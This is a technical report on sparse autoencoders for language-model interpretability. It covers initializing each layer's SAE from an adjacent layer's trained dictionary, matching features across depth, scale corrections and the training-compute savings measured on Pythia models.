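# Initializing Sparse Autoencoders from Adjacent Layers and Matching Their Features Across Depth

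## Sparse autoencoders and what neighbouring layers share

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on a language model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large set. Researchers hope that each direction will represent something a person can recognise, such as a surname or the inside of a quotation. A language model has dozens of layers, and researchers usually train a separate SAE for each, starting from random weights.

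That looks wasteful, because neighbouring layers carry much of the same information. A warm start uses this overlap by initializing the SAE for one layer with the trained weights of the SAE from the layer before. Another approach trains the SAEs as usual and then matches their features, so that a researcher can follow one feature through the model's layers. Whether either approach works depends on what an SAE computes and what the layers have in common.

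### What an SAE computes

Individual neurons in a language model tend to respond to several unrelated things. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the standard explanation, superposition, which is that the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, so with more than n features, some directions must overlap, and a reading of one feature picks up a little of the others. This interference stays tolerable as long as few features are active at once, and SAEs rely on the same sparsity to separate the features. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained an SAE on a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) with one layer, and much of the later work modifies their design.

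Take an activation x, a vector of n numbers. The encoder turns it into m feature activations, and the decoder turns those back into an approximation of x:

f(x) = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here m is larger than n by an expansion factor, usually a power of two. Each of the m hidden units reads along one direction, a row of W_enc, and writes along another, a column of W_dec. In this report, a "feature" is a hidden unit together with these two directions, and the "dictionary" is the full set of decoder columns. "Feature" can also mean, more loosely, a property that the model itself represents, and how closely the two correspond is an open question. The decoder bias b_dec acts as a typical activation, which the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. The encoder bias b_enc shifts the threshold at which each feature becomes active.

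In the original design, training minimises the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the feature activations, and λ sets how much reconstruction accuracy to trade for sparsity. Halving a feature's encoder weights and bias while doubling its decoder column lowers the penalty without changing the reconstruction or making the activations sparser. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing the length of every decoder column at one.

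The function σ determines which features are active. Early SAEs used ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, explain its weakness with a toy feature whose value before σ is high when the feature is present and low, but not always negative, when it is absent. ReLU keeps the small positive values, which are false positives. Lowering the bias removes them but also reduces every genuine activation by the same amount, so the SAE systematically underestimates how strongly features are present.

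Rajamanoharan and colleagues address this with JumpReLU, which gives each feature a learned threshold θ. Values below θ become zero and values above it pass unchanged. With θ = 0.5, an input of 0.4 becomes 0 and an input of 0.9 stays 0.9. A ReLU with its bias lowered by 0.5 would reduce the 0.9 to 0.4. The loss replaces the L1 penalty with a count of active features. This count does not change when a threshold moves very slightly, so its ordinary gradient is zero. The researchers therefore estimate the gradient of the expected loss from inputs that fall in a narrow window around θ.

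TopK keeps the k largest feature values for each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used it in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) to train an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 activations.

Wide SAEs often end up with many features that never activate. These features receive no gradient from the reconstruction error, so they stay inactive. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead after 10 million tokens without an activation, and without countermeasures up to 90% of features died in their tests. They reduced this mainly by starting each encoder row parallel to its decoder column and by adding an auxiliary loss. For this loss, the few hundred dead features with the largest values are used to reconstruct the leftover error x − x̂, and the squared error of that reconstruction is added to the main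 loss with a small weight, typically 1/32. This gives the dead features a gradient towards reconstructing what the live ones miss. The auxiliary loss added about 10% to the computation, and only 7% of features ended up dead in the 16-million-feature SAE.

An SAE's loss does not depend on the order of its features. Swapping features 12 and 40, along with their encoder rows, biases, thresholds and decoder columns, leaves the output unchanged for every input. The random initialization determines which of the m! equivalent orderings training produces, so feature 12 of one independently trained SAE has no relation to feature 12 of another, even when both come from the same layer and the same data. A warm-started SAE, however, begins with the copied features in their original positions. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) used this in *Accelerating Sparse Autoencoder Training via Layer-Wise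 Transfer Learning in Large Language Models* to compare warm-started SAEs with their parents index by index. They left out the comparison between SAEs trained from scratch as too demanding. It would involve about 17 billion pairs of features for two dictionaries of 131,072 features each.

### The residual stream

Neighbouring layers overlap because of how a transformer passes information along. Each layer adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream:

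x(i+1) = x(i) + u(i)

where u(i) is the update that layer i computes from x(i). Unrolled, the stream at any depth is the embedding of the input token plus the sum of all the updates so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, drew the consequence that matters here: information stays in the stream unless some later layer actively removes it. They also saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do remove things, by writing the negative of what they read.

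After the layer, the component of x along a feature direction d is d·x(i) + d·u(i), so the update changes it only by d·u(i). In a space of n dimensions, a vector's component along a random direction is typically about 1/√n of its length, or 1/64 when n = 4096. A large update can therefore leave the components along most directions almost unchanged, unless the layer's weights direct the update along them.

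In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured the cosine similarity between each layer's update and the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten grade-school maths problems. They interpret a cosine near zero as writing something new, a negative one as erasing existing content and a positive one as strengthening it. For much of the first half of the network, the updates tended to erase. Around the middle, they switched to strengthening. From that point they were also much smaller relative to the stream, except in the last few layers. They warn that superposition makes the sign harder to interpret this way. If the interpretation is roughly right, though, a dictionary should carry over more easily between neighbouring layers in the second half of a model than in the first.

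The stream also tends to get longer with depth. Its squared length after an update is

‖x + u‖² = ‖x‖² + 2 x·u + ‖u‖²

and since the last term is never negative, the vector grows unless the update points backwards far enough to cancel it. In GPT2-XL, Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, found growth of about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, which compounds to nearly fivefold. Perpendicular updates of the size they observed would have produced far less, so the updates must point partly along the stream. That is unsurprising, as *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) notes, given that each layer computes its update from the stream in the first place. Heimersheim and Turner's favoured guess about the purpose is that a layer sees only a rescaled copy of the stream, which makes old content hard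 to cancel exactly but easy to drown out with something larger.

The amount of growth varies considerably between models. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports a factor of 4.3 across the layers it analysed in GPT-2 small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base and 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B, while Heimersheim and Turner found some models in which the length falls over part of the depth. This matters for SAEs because two layers can use the same directions at different scales. A JumpReLU threshold is an absolute number, so one that suits layer 10 may be too low for layer 20.

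### How much neighbouring layers overlap

Angular distance compares the streams at two layers while ignoring their lengths:

d(x, y) = (1/π) arccos( x·y / (‖x‖‖y‖) )

Angular distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 0.5 for perpendicular ones and 1 for opposites. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) computed it for seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*. Deeper layers generally resembled their neighbours more than shallow ones did, but the very last layer was a marked exception. They then deleted the layers that changed the residual stream least. With a little retraining, Llama-2-70B could lose up to about half its layers before its score on multiple-choice knowledge questions collapsed. Its accuracy on maths problems fell as soon as any layers were removed, so a layer that barely changes the stream's direction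 can still do work the model needs.

Angle is a sensible way to compare layers for SAEs. In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) point out that when decoder columns have length one, feature activations depend on the angle between the activation and the feature direction, so activations separated by a small angle should switch on similar features. They measured these angles in Pythia, a family of small open models, on a scale where 0.5 is a right angle. Excluding the last layer, the two layers of Pythia-160M farthest apart in angle are at 0.45. The closest pair is at about 0.19 (34 degrees, a cosine of roughly 0.83), and the closest pair in the larger Pythia-1B is at about 0.14 (25 degrees, a cosine of roughly 0.91). Adjacent layers in these models are therefore similar, but no two are near-copies.

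Other measures make neighbouring layers look more alike, but much of the resemblance comes from the residual connection, which adds each layer's input to its output. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, cite earlier work that found near-perfect linear relations between adjacent layers, with a similarity above 0.99 that dropped substantially once the residual part was removed. They quantify this effect with an "effective depth", which equals the number of layers if all are unrelated and 1 if all are the same. Even if every layer wrote an update perpendicular to all the others, a model of L layers would have an effective depth of only 2L/(L+1), which is below 2 however deep the model is. Fifteen of the sixteen models they measured were 20% to 44% below that value, and they attribute most of the gap to correlations between updates. High similarity between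 layers is therefore poor evidence that a layer adds nothing.

The similarity score behind effective depth does not change when one layer's activations are rotated. A dictionary is a list of fixed directions, so after a rotation it would no longer match the activations. A high score between two layers therefore does not quite show that a dictionary will transfer from one to the other.

### Scoring and comparing SAEs

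Four measures recur in work on reusing and matching SAEs. The last builds on the decoder cosine, which is the cosine of the angle between two features' decoder directions.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Average number of active features per token | If 60 of 24,576 features are non-zero on a token, its L0 is 60 |
| Fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) | Squared reconstruction error as a share of the activations' variance | An FVU of 0.1 means the reconstruction misses a tenth of the variance |
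| Cross-entropy loss score | How much of the damage from zeroing the activation the reconstruction avoids: 0 matches zeroing, 1 is perfect | Prediction loss 3.0 normally, 11.0 with zeros, 3.4 with the SAE: (11.0 − 3.4)/(11.0 − 3.0) = 0.95 |
| Mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS) | For each feature in one dictionary, the highest decoder cosine with any feature in the other; then the average | Best cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 give 0.7 |

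FVU suits comparisons across depth because dividing by the variance corrects for the growth in scale. The cross-entropy score is less trustworthy because its baseline, zeroing the residual stream, damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE scored 98.2%, yet with that SAE inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

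MMCS can change when the two dictionaries swap roles, and several features can have the same best match. A good score on the usual tests also doesn't prove that training found the right directions. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random initialization scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations. This result complicates the evaluation of SAEs initialized with directions from another layer.

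### The cost of one SAE per layer

Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. An SAE with an expansion factor of 32 has 131,072 features, and its encoder and decoder together hold 2 × 4,096 × 131,072 weights, or about 1.07 billion. One SAE per layer for the residual stream alone adds up to about 34 billion parameters, more than four times the size of the model. Researchers often want further sets for the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer.

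In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi and colleagues write the total compute for L layers as A + LT, where A is the compute needed to run the model and collect activations, and T is the compute needed to train one SAE. A is counted once because a single run of the model can supply activations for every layer. In their Pythia experiments, they trained each SAE on a billion tokens. Interpreting the features afterwards can cost thousands of dollars, even when a language model writes the descriptions. A warm start aims to reduce T, on the theory that a neighbouring layer's dictionary is a better starting point than random directions.

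## Copying a neighbouring layer's dictionary as the starting point

Suppose the SAE for layer 7 is trained and the one for layer 8 is not. A warm start initializes the layer 8 SAE with all of the layer 7 SAE's parameters: the encoder W_enc, the decoder W_dec, both biases and, in a JumpReLU SAE, the thresholds θ. The shapes match because the residual stream has the same number of dimensions at every layer. Training then updates all of these parameters on activations from layer 8. Ghilardi and colleagues write SAE(i←j) for an SAE initialized from layer j's and then trained on layer i.

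A forward start copies from the preceding layer (j = i − 1), and a backward start copies from the next layer (j = i + 1). The first layer therefore has no forward start, and the last layer has no backward start.

### Random directions and data points

Most SAEs start from random directions. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) used a typical recipe for more than 400 SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 models. They draw the decoder at random, scale each column to length one and start the encoder as the decoder's transpose, so each feature initially reads along the same direction it writes. The biases start at zero and the thresholds at 0.001. The encoder and decoder weights can then diverge during training.

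In an SAE that starts this way, nearly half the features fire on any given token, because the threshold is low and a random direction is as likely to point towards an activation as away from it. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, that is about 8,000, and training has to reduce the number to perhaps a hundred. Some recipes start dense on purpose. The January 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* sets each encoder bias so that about 10,000 features fire on each input, which its researchers think is important for avoiding dead features, and then increases the sparsity penalty from zero over the whole run. A warm-started SAE skips most of this progression from dense to sparse, because its features are already selective and its encoder rows have already moved away from their decoder columns as the neighbouring layer required.

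Researchers had tried informed initializations before anyone copied a dictionary between layers. In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders more quickly*, Peigné used samples of the training data as the initial dictionary. Peigné reasoned that each data point is a sum of a few true features, so it should lie closer to them than a random direction does. The test used synthetic data with 256, 512 or 1,024 known features in 128 dimensions, so Peigné could score a dictionary by its MMCS with the true features. Dictionaries made of raw data points started at about 0.65, while random orthogonal directions started below 0.30.

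The head start did not last past a score of 0.95, above which the orthogonal start was always faster. Peigné hypothesized that the final gains depend on rare features, which are either missing from a random sample of data or obscured by common ones. Seeding part of the dictionary with likely rare features helped, and the best variant reached 0.99 about 10% sooner than the orthogonal start. This variant found its candidates by grouping the data into clusters and subtracting a cluster's centre from a random member of that cluster. Peigné calls these results "a bit weird and not very conclusive", and they cover only two of the three synthetic set-ups.

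Initializing from data points did better on a real model. The October 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describes a method that subtracts the mean from randomly chosen activations and blends each one with a random vector, giving the data a weight of 0.8. The resulting vectors become the encoder rows, and the decoder is the transpose. On an SAE with 524,000 features, trained on a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that had only been through pretraining, this reduced L0 by about 17% and squared error by about 4%. Peigné measured speed rather than quality, so the two results don't conflict.

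If Peigné's hypothesis is right, it favours warm starts, because a neighbouring layer's trained dictionary contains rare features that took many tokens to learn, and a few randomly chosen activations mostly lack them. But it would also make a good initial score weak evidence that training will finish quickly.

### The Pythia-160M experiment

Ghilardi and colleagues ran the original experiment on Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 dimensions. Each SAE uses JumpReLU and an expansion factor of 8, which gives it 6,144 features and about 9.4 million weights, less than a hundredth of the size of the Llama 3 8B SAE described earlier. They trained the SAEs on residual stream activations taken after each layer's feed-forward part, using text from the Pile, a public collection of training data.

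| Setting | From scratch | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | New SAE | Copy of an adjacent layer's SAE |
| Training tokens | 1 billion | 500 million, saved every 100 million |
| Learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Batch size | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Sparsity coefficient λ | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The researchers first trained an SAE from scratch at each of the 12 layers. They then made every possible copy between adjacent layers, 11 forward and 11 backward, so each warm-started SAE can be compared with a from-scratch SAE for the same layer. Someone using the method to save compute would train only alternate layers from scratch. Counting from 0, they would train layers 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 and copy each SAE one layer up, or train the odd-numbered layers and copy each SAE one layer down.

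The fine-tuning runs use a third of the original learning rate. A low rate is sensible when the starting weights are already good, since large steps could destroy what was copied. But the warm-started and from-scratch SAEs then differ in both initialization and learning rate, and the paper does not include a from-scratch run at the lower rate to separate the two effects.

### What transfers before any fine-tuning

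Before any fine-tuning, Ghilardi and colleagues used each of the 12 SAEs to reconstruct the activations of every layer. The 12-by-12 grid of cross-entropy scores shows partial zero-shot transfer, mostly between neighbouring layers. Transfer is especially strong between layers 5 and 6, where each layer's SAE scores almost as well on the other layer as that layer's own SAE does. They judge transfer between other layers too unreliable for practical use, even though the score is lenient towards poor reconstructions.

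The grid is also asymmetric, because SAEs reconstruct the preceding layer better than the following one. The paper attributes transfer between neighbours to the small angles between their activations. In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi and colleagues add that reconstruction gets worse as the angle grows. The angle can explain why SAEs transfer better to neighbouring layers than to distant ones, but not why direction matters, since the angle between two layers is the same in either direction.

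A natural explanation is that layers add to the residual stream, so the dictionary for layer 4 still contains most of layer 3's directions, along with some new ones for what layer 4 has added. The dictionary for layer 3 lacks these new directions.

A second set of SAEs allows a partial test. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) is mainly about a single SAE shared by all layers. For comparison, they also trained ordinary single-layer TopK SAEs (k = 32, 32,768 features) on Pythia-70m, a six-layer model, and tested each on the other layers. They left out the last layer, whose activations represent only the model's next-token predictions. The table gives the fraction of variance unexplained for each pair of neighbouring layers (lower is better).

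| Layers | Later SAE on the earlier layer | Earlier SAE on the later layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.296 | 0.380 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.427 | 0.473 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.338 | 0.439 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.404 | 0.474 |

The same asymmetry appears in all four pairs. It remains after subtracting the error of each layer's own SAE (between 0.067 and 0.136), so earlier layers being easier to reconstruct doesn't fully explain it. The transfer is also only partial, since a neighbour's SAE in the table leaves roughly three to five times as much variance unexplained as the layer's own. Substituting a neighbour's reconstruction into the model raised its prediction loss by 0.87 to 2.31, compared with 0.18 to 0.54 for the layer's own SAE.

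Over longer distances, the pattern reverses. The layer 4 SAE leaves 87% of the variance at layer 0 unexplained, whereas the layer 0 SAE leaves only 68% unexplained at layer 4. A weaker version of the explanation fits these results better, in which most directions survive one layer, but over several layers the model erases some of them or they become too minor for the dictionary to include. If later dictionaries kept all the earlier directions and added to them, the later SAE should reconstruct better at any distance. The erasing updates that Csordás and colleagues found in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B also suggest that some directions are lost. Still, the evidence for the reversal comes from five SAEs on one very small model, and reconstruction error cannot show which directions the two dictionaries share.

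A warm start can copy the SAE from the layer before or the layer after. Layers 1, 2 and 3 of Pythia-70m have a tested neighbour on each side. The later layer's SAE does better on prediction loss at all three. It also leaves less variance unexplained at layers 2 and 3, but the earlier layer's SAE leaves less at layer 1. This is a modest reason to expect backward starts, which copy the later SAE, to begin ahead of forward starts. In Pythia-160M, backward starts also reconstructed better after fine-tuning.

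### What a copy gets wrong when activations grow

Growth in the residual stream creates another problem for a copied SAE. The argument below is a derivation, not an experimental result. Suppose the new layer's activations are exactly s times the old ones, so y = sx. The directions are still right, and the copy should produce s times the old reconstruction. Write z = W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc for the old SAE's values before the activation function. If both biases are multiplied by s, the new values are W_enc(sx − s·b_dec) + s·b_enc = sz. A feature that was active when z > θ should now be active when sz > sθ, so its threshold must also grow by s. Every active feature is then s times as large, and the unchanged decoder plus s·b_dec gives s times the old reconstruction. The correction is therefore

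b_enc → s·b_enc, b_dec → s·b_dec, θ → s·θ

with both weight matrices left alone. A plain copy leaves out all three changes, and its values become

sz + (s − 1)(W_enc b_dec − b_enc)

When the biases are zero, only the threshold is wrong. With θ = 0.5 and s = 1.5, a value of 0.4, which the threshold used to block, becomes 0.6 and gets through. A negative encoder bias increases the error, because the second term then adds a positive amount. The old decoder bias is also smaller than the new typical activation, so the features have to make up the difference. A forward start into a layer with larger activations therefore tends to switch on too many features, while a backward start, where s is below 1, tends to miss weak but genuine ones. TopK SAEs are less affected, since multiplying every value by s does not change which k are largest, but their biases still need rescaling.

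The training loss has the same problem. Squared error grows by a factor of s², an L1 penalty grows by a factor of s, and the count of active features does not change. Keeping the old balance between accuracy and sparsity would require multiplying λ by s for the L1 penalty and by s² for the count. With λ fixed, as in the Pythia-160M experiment, fine-tuning on larger activations puts relatively less pressure on the SAE to be sparse.

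The effect of this growth depends on the model and on how many layers apart the source and target are. Heimersheim and Turner found that residual stream norms in GPT2-XL grow 4.5% per layer. At that rate, a threshold of 0.5 copied one layer forward acts like a threshold of 0.48, which fine-tuning should easily correct. Copied ten layers forward, it acts like 0.32. Activations also change direction between layers, so correcting the scale can fix only part of the mismatch.

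Something similar happens when people reuse SAEs between models. In *The L0 of the SAE does not quite match*, Gemma Scope user ShayanShamsi described running an SAE from the base version of Gemma 2 9B on the instruction-tuned version. The SAE's listed L0 was 68, but the measured L0 averaged about 105, excluding the first token. Google replied that instruction-tuned models generally have larger activations, so more features fire. The two versions also differ in other ways, so this result supports the derivation but doesn't isolate the effect of scale.

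Researchers already normalize activations for other reasons. Lieberum and colleagues divide them by a fixed number so that their mean squared length is one. This lets the same training settings work across layers and sites, where raw lengths can vary by orders of magnitude. After training, they rescale the SAE's parameters to accept raw activations again. A warm start between two such SAEs would avoid the scale problem if the parameters were copied before this rescaling. With the published weights, which are already rescaled, s would be the ratio of the two layers' normalizing numbers.

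Ghilardi and colleagues do not mention normalizing activations or rescaling the copy. Some of the poor zero-shot transfer in their grid could be a scale error that a single multiplication would remove, and their fine-tuning may have used some of its tokens to correct it. But scale is unlikely to explain the whole asymmetry, because Lawson and colleagues standardize activations to zero mean and unit variance before the encoder, and their SAEs still do better on the preceding layer.

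A fuller correction would replace the single factor s with a learned map, y ≈ Ax + c, where A is a matrix and c an offset. The copied decoder becomes A·W_dec, the encoder becomes W_enc·A⁻¹ and the decoder bias becomes A·b_dec + c, while the encoder bias and thresholds stay the same. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) uses maps of this kind to move SAE weights between models of different sizes. The closest test between layers of one model used the tuned lens, a set of learned maps that translate each layer's activations into the terms of the final layer. Lawson and colleagues found that, in Pythia-70m, training and testing single-layer SAEs on the translated activations made them worse at reconstructing other layers. The tuned lens is fitted to reproduce the model's final predictions, though, so a map fitted directly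 from one layer's activations to the next might do better.

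## How much training a warm start saves

A copied SAE still needs fine-tuning, so a warm start is worth using only if fine-tuning takes much less compute than training from scratch. "Faster" can mean that a warm-started SAE reaches a given loss in fewer tokens, that it reaches a lower loss than a from-scratch SAE trained on the same number of tokens, or that warm starts reduce the total compute needed to train SAEs for every layer of a model. That total also depends on how many layers still need full training and how much compute it takes to run the language model to collect activations.

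One of these can be true without the others. Peigné's data-point dictionaries started far ahead on synthetic data but later fell behind, so whether they seem fast or slow depends on when the test stops. If every second layer trains from scratch, warm starts can save at most half of the SAE training, however quickly the other layers learn.

### Reconstruction after fine-tuning

Ghilardi and colleagues compared each fine-tuning checkpoint with SAEs fully trained from scratch. After 100 million tokens of fine-tuning, forward and backward starts were almost as good as the from-scratch SAEs or better, on average over layers, and they kept improving. Backward starts averaged better than forward starts on both squared error and cross-entropy score.

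These averages cover different layers, though. The from-scratch average includes all 12 layers, while the forward average leaves out layer 0 and the backward average leaves out layer 11. Squared error is in raw units, so layers with large activations can dominate the average. If the last layer has the largest error, leaving it out would lower the backward average even if backward starts were no better than training from scratch.

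Comparing each layer with itself avoids this problem. For that, Ghilardi and colleagues use a normalized score:

normalized score = (S_tuned − S_copy) / (S_own − S_copy)

S_copy is the cross-entropy score of the neighbour's SAE before fine-tuning, S_tuned is its score afterwards, and S_own is the score of the layer's own SAE trained from scratch. A value of 0 means fine-tuning did not improve the score, 1 means the warm-started SAE matched the from-scratch one, and anything above 1 means it scored better.

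| Layer | Forward, 100M tokens | Forward, 500M | Backward, 100M | Backward, 500M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.988 | 0.997 |
| 1 | 0.962 | 0.972 | 0.927 | 0.951 |
| 2 | 0.960 | 0.975 | 0.964 | 0.975 |
| 3 | 0.983 | 1.005 | 1.052 | 1.098 |
| 4 | 0.920 | 0.946 | 0.803 | 0.827 |
| 5 | 0.865 | 0.881 | 0.375 | 0.425 |
| 6 | 0.439 | 0.488 | 0.801 | 0.814 |
| 7 | 0.955 | 0.991 | 1.044 | 1.056 |
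| 8 | 0.948 | 0.964 | 0.920 | 0.913 |
| 9 | 0.858 | 0.929 | 1.005 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 0.944 | 0.981 | 0.939 | 0.976 |
| 11 | 1.003 | 1.006 | – | – |

At 100 million tokens, one of the 11 forward starts and three of the 11 backward starts had caught up with the from-scratch SAE. The median was about 0.95 for forward starts and 0.94 for backward starts, and by 500 million tokens both medians were just over 0.97. A typical warm-started SAE therefore closes nearly all of the gap but stays slightly below the from-scratch SAE. "Equal or superior" describes the best layers fairly but slightly overstates the results for the rest.

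The two lowest scores, 0.44 for the forward start at layer 6 and 0.38 for the backward start at layer 5, are low because the SAEs for these two layers are almost interchangeable before any fine-tuning, which makes the gap in the denominator tiny. Suppose a layer's own SAE scores 0.960. A copy that starts at 0.800 and reaches 0.950 has a normalized score of 0.94. A copy that starts at 0.955 and reaches 0.957 has a normalized score of only 0.40, even though it ends up closer to 0.960. The layers where copying works best can therefore have the worst normalized scores. We also can't tell from the table whether forward or backward starts are better, because the two directions begin from different copies.

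Most of the progress comes early. Training from 100 million to 500 million tokens closes only about half of the remaining gap at a typical layer, and some runs barely improve. For example, the backward start at layer 6 goes from 0.801 to 0.814. This could mean the SAE has settled into a slightly worse solution, the low learning rate is limiting its progress, or the gap at this layer is also small.

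### Circuits, human ratings and logit attribution

An SAE can reconstruct activations well even if its features don't help explain the model. Ghilardi and colleagues therefore tested the features on three standard tasks: identifying which person in a sentence is the indirect object, completing a comparison with a larger number, and making a verb agree with its subject. Each example has a correct and an incorrect answer. The measure m is the difference between the model's logits for the two answers, where a logit is the raw score the model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities.

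They ranked the features by their estimated effect on m and kept the top ones as a "circuit" C. They then fixed every other feature at its mean activation and computed

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m(M) is the result for the intact model and m(∅) is the result with all features fixed at their means. A faithfulness of 0.8 means that the chosen features account for 80% of the model's performance on the task. The circuits had 123 to 492 features, or 2% to 8% of the dictionary. Completeness uses the same ratio but fixes the most important features at their means instead, between 4 and 100 of them, and leaves the others alone. A low value is good here, because it means that the task needed those features.

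Both kinds of warm-started SAE had better average faithfulness and completeness than the SAEs trained from scratch, with little difference between the two directions. Human raters found no significant difference in how many features they could interpret. They judged 32 random features per SAE, which is enough to rule out a large drop in quality but not a modest one. If 80% of an SAE's features are interpretable, a sample of 32 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

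Backward starts had done better on reconstruction, but direct logit attribution gave a different ranking. This measure multiplies a feature's activation by how much its decoder direction pushes the model towards the correct answer rather than the incorrect one. On 64 handwritten prompts, such as "The square root of 9 is", forward starts consistently scored above the from-scratch SAEs and backward starts below them.

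The uneven averages could explain some of this reversal. If attribution is larger near the output, leaving out layer 0 alone would raise the average for forward starts above the baseline, and leaving out layer 11 would lower the average for backward starts below it. If squared error also rises with depth, the same unevenness would favour backward starts on reconstruction. Comparing the directions on layers 1 to 10 only would remove this effect. Without that comparison, the evidence for preferring either direction is weak.

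### From tokens to compute

Training 12 SAEs from scratch on a billion tokens each takes 12 billion tokens. If only every other layer's SAE is trained from scratch, those six use 6 billion. Fine-tuning the six warm-started SAEs on 100 million tokens each brings the total to 6.6 billion, a saving of 45%. At 500 million tokens each, the total is 9 billion, a saving of 25%. In general, if fine-tuning takes a fraction f of the tokens in a full run, this scheme saves (1 − f)/2 of the total.

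The main text of the paper gives different figures of 42% fewer training steps with forward starts and 46% fewer with backward starts. The appendix it cites for details includes calculations for only the 25% and 45% savings, so readers can check only those. Under the formula above, a saving of 42% would correspond to 160 million tokens of fine-tuning per layer and 46% to 80 million, which is before the first saved checkpoint.

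A count of training tokens leaves out the compute needed to run the language model. In the formula A + LT, A is that compute and T is the compute needed to train each SAE. Ghilardi and colleagues report in *Group-SAE* that, for Pythia-160M and a billion tokens, 12 SAEs take 1.34 × 10¹⁸ operations in total and six take 0.77 × 10¹⁸. The difference is the compute for six SAEs, so T is about 0.095 × 10¹⁸ operations and A is about 0.20 × 10¹⁸.

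This calculation assumes that L is 12, although the researchers always gave the last layer its own SAE when they grouped layers. Their figures for two larger models support the assumption. If L is the full number of layers, T is about 10nm operations per token in all three models, where n is the dimension of the residual stream and m is the number of features. Standard training should take about that many operations, because the encoder and decoder take 2nm each to run and the gradients take another 6nm (2nm for each weight matrix and 2nm to pass the error back to the features).

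For the alternating scheme, the saving in compute is then

saving = (L/2)(1 − f)T / (A + LT)

which gives 38% with 100 million tokens of fine-tuning and 21% with 500 million. But the *Group-SAE* dictionaries have 12,288 features, twice as many as those in the warm-start experiment. With 6,144 features, T halves while A stays the same, and the savings fall to 33% and 18%.

The formula leaves out the extra storage or computation that warm starts require. All 12 from-scratch SAEs can train during a single run of the language model, but a warm-started SAE has to wait until its neighbour has finished. Training it therefore requires either storing the activations or running the language model again. Storing them for six layers of Pythia-160M, at two bytes per number, takes about 0.9 terabytes for 100 million tokens and 4.6 terabytes for 500 million.

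| What the calculation includes | Saving, 100M tokens of fine-tuning | Saving, 500M tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens only | 45% | 25% |
| One model run, 12,288 features | 38% | 21% |
| One model run, 6,144 features | 33% | 18% |
| A second model run for fine-tuning, 6,144 features | 31% | 5% |

Without stored activations, a warm start saves very little training if fine-tuning uses 500 million tokens, but the saving remains at 100 million. The case for the method therefore depends heavily on short fine-tuning runs being good enough.

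In larger models with wide SAEs, running the model accounts for a smaller share of the compute. The Llama 3 8B example from earlier has 32 layers and 131,072 features per SAE. Each SAE takes about 5.4 billion operations per token by the 10nm rule, and running the model takes roughly 16 billion, at two operations per parameter. The 32 SAEs together take about ten times as much compute as running the model, and the alternating scheme would save about 41% or 23%. This calculation covers only the compute per token. Results from Pythia-160M don't show how many tokens of fine-tuning SAEs on an 8-billion-parameter model would need.

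### Chaining warm starts

Instead of training SAEs for half the layers from scratch, one could train a single SAE from scratch, use it to initialize the next layer's SAE, fine-tune that one, and continue this way through the model. For Pythia-160M, this would take 1 billion tokens plus 11 fine-tuning runs. The total would be 2.1 billion tokens with short runs, saving 82.5%, or 6.5 billion with long runs, saving 46%. With 12,288 features and one model run, the compute savings would be about 70% and 39%, respectively.

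Ghilardi and colleagues copied only fully trained SAEs, so they did not test whether quality holds up when the source is itself a briefly fine-tuned copy. Small faults could accumulate along a chain of such copies. For example, a feature that dies at one layer starts out dead at the next, where it also receives no reconstruction gradient.

Chaining also prevents the SAEs from all being trained in parallel. Someone with 12 processors can train 12 SAEs from scratch in the time it takes to train one. The alternating scheme takes 1.1 times as long with short fine-tuning runs, because half the SAEs have to wait for the other half. A full chain takes 2.1 times as long with short runs and 6.5 times with long ones, and leaves most of the processors idle. Starting in the middle and working outwards would reduce these figures to 1.6 and 4. The method therefore suits people with little hardware and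 plenty of time better than it suits large laboratories, which usually want all their SAEs quickly.

### The missing short run

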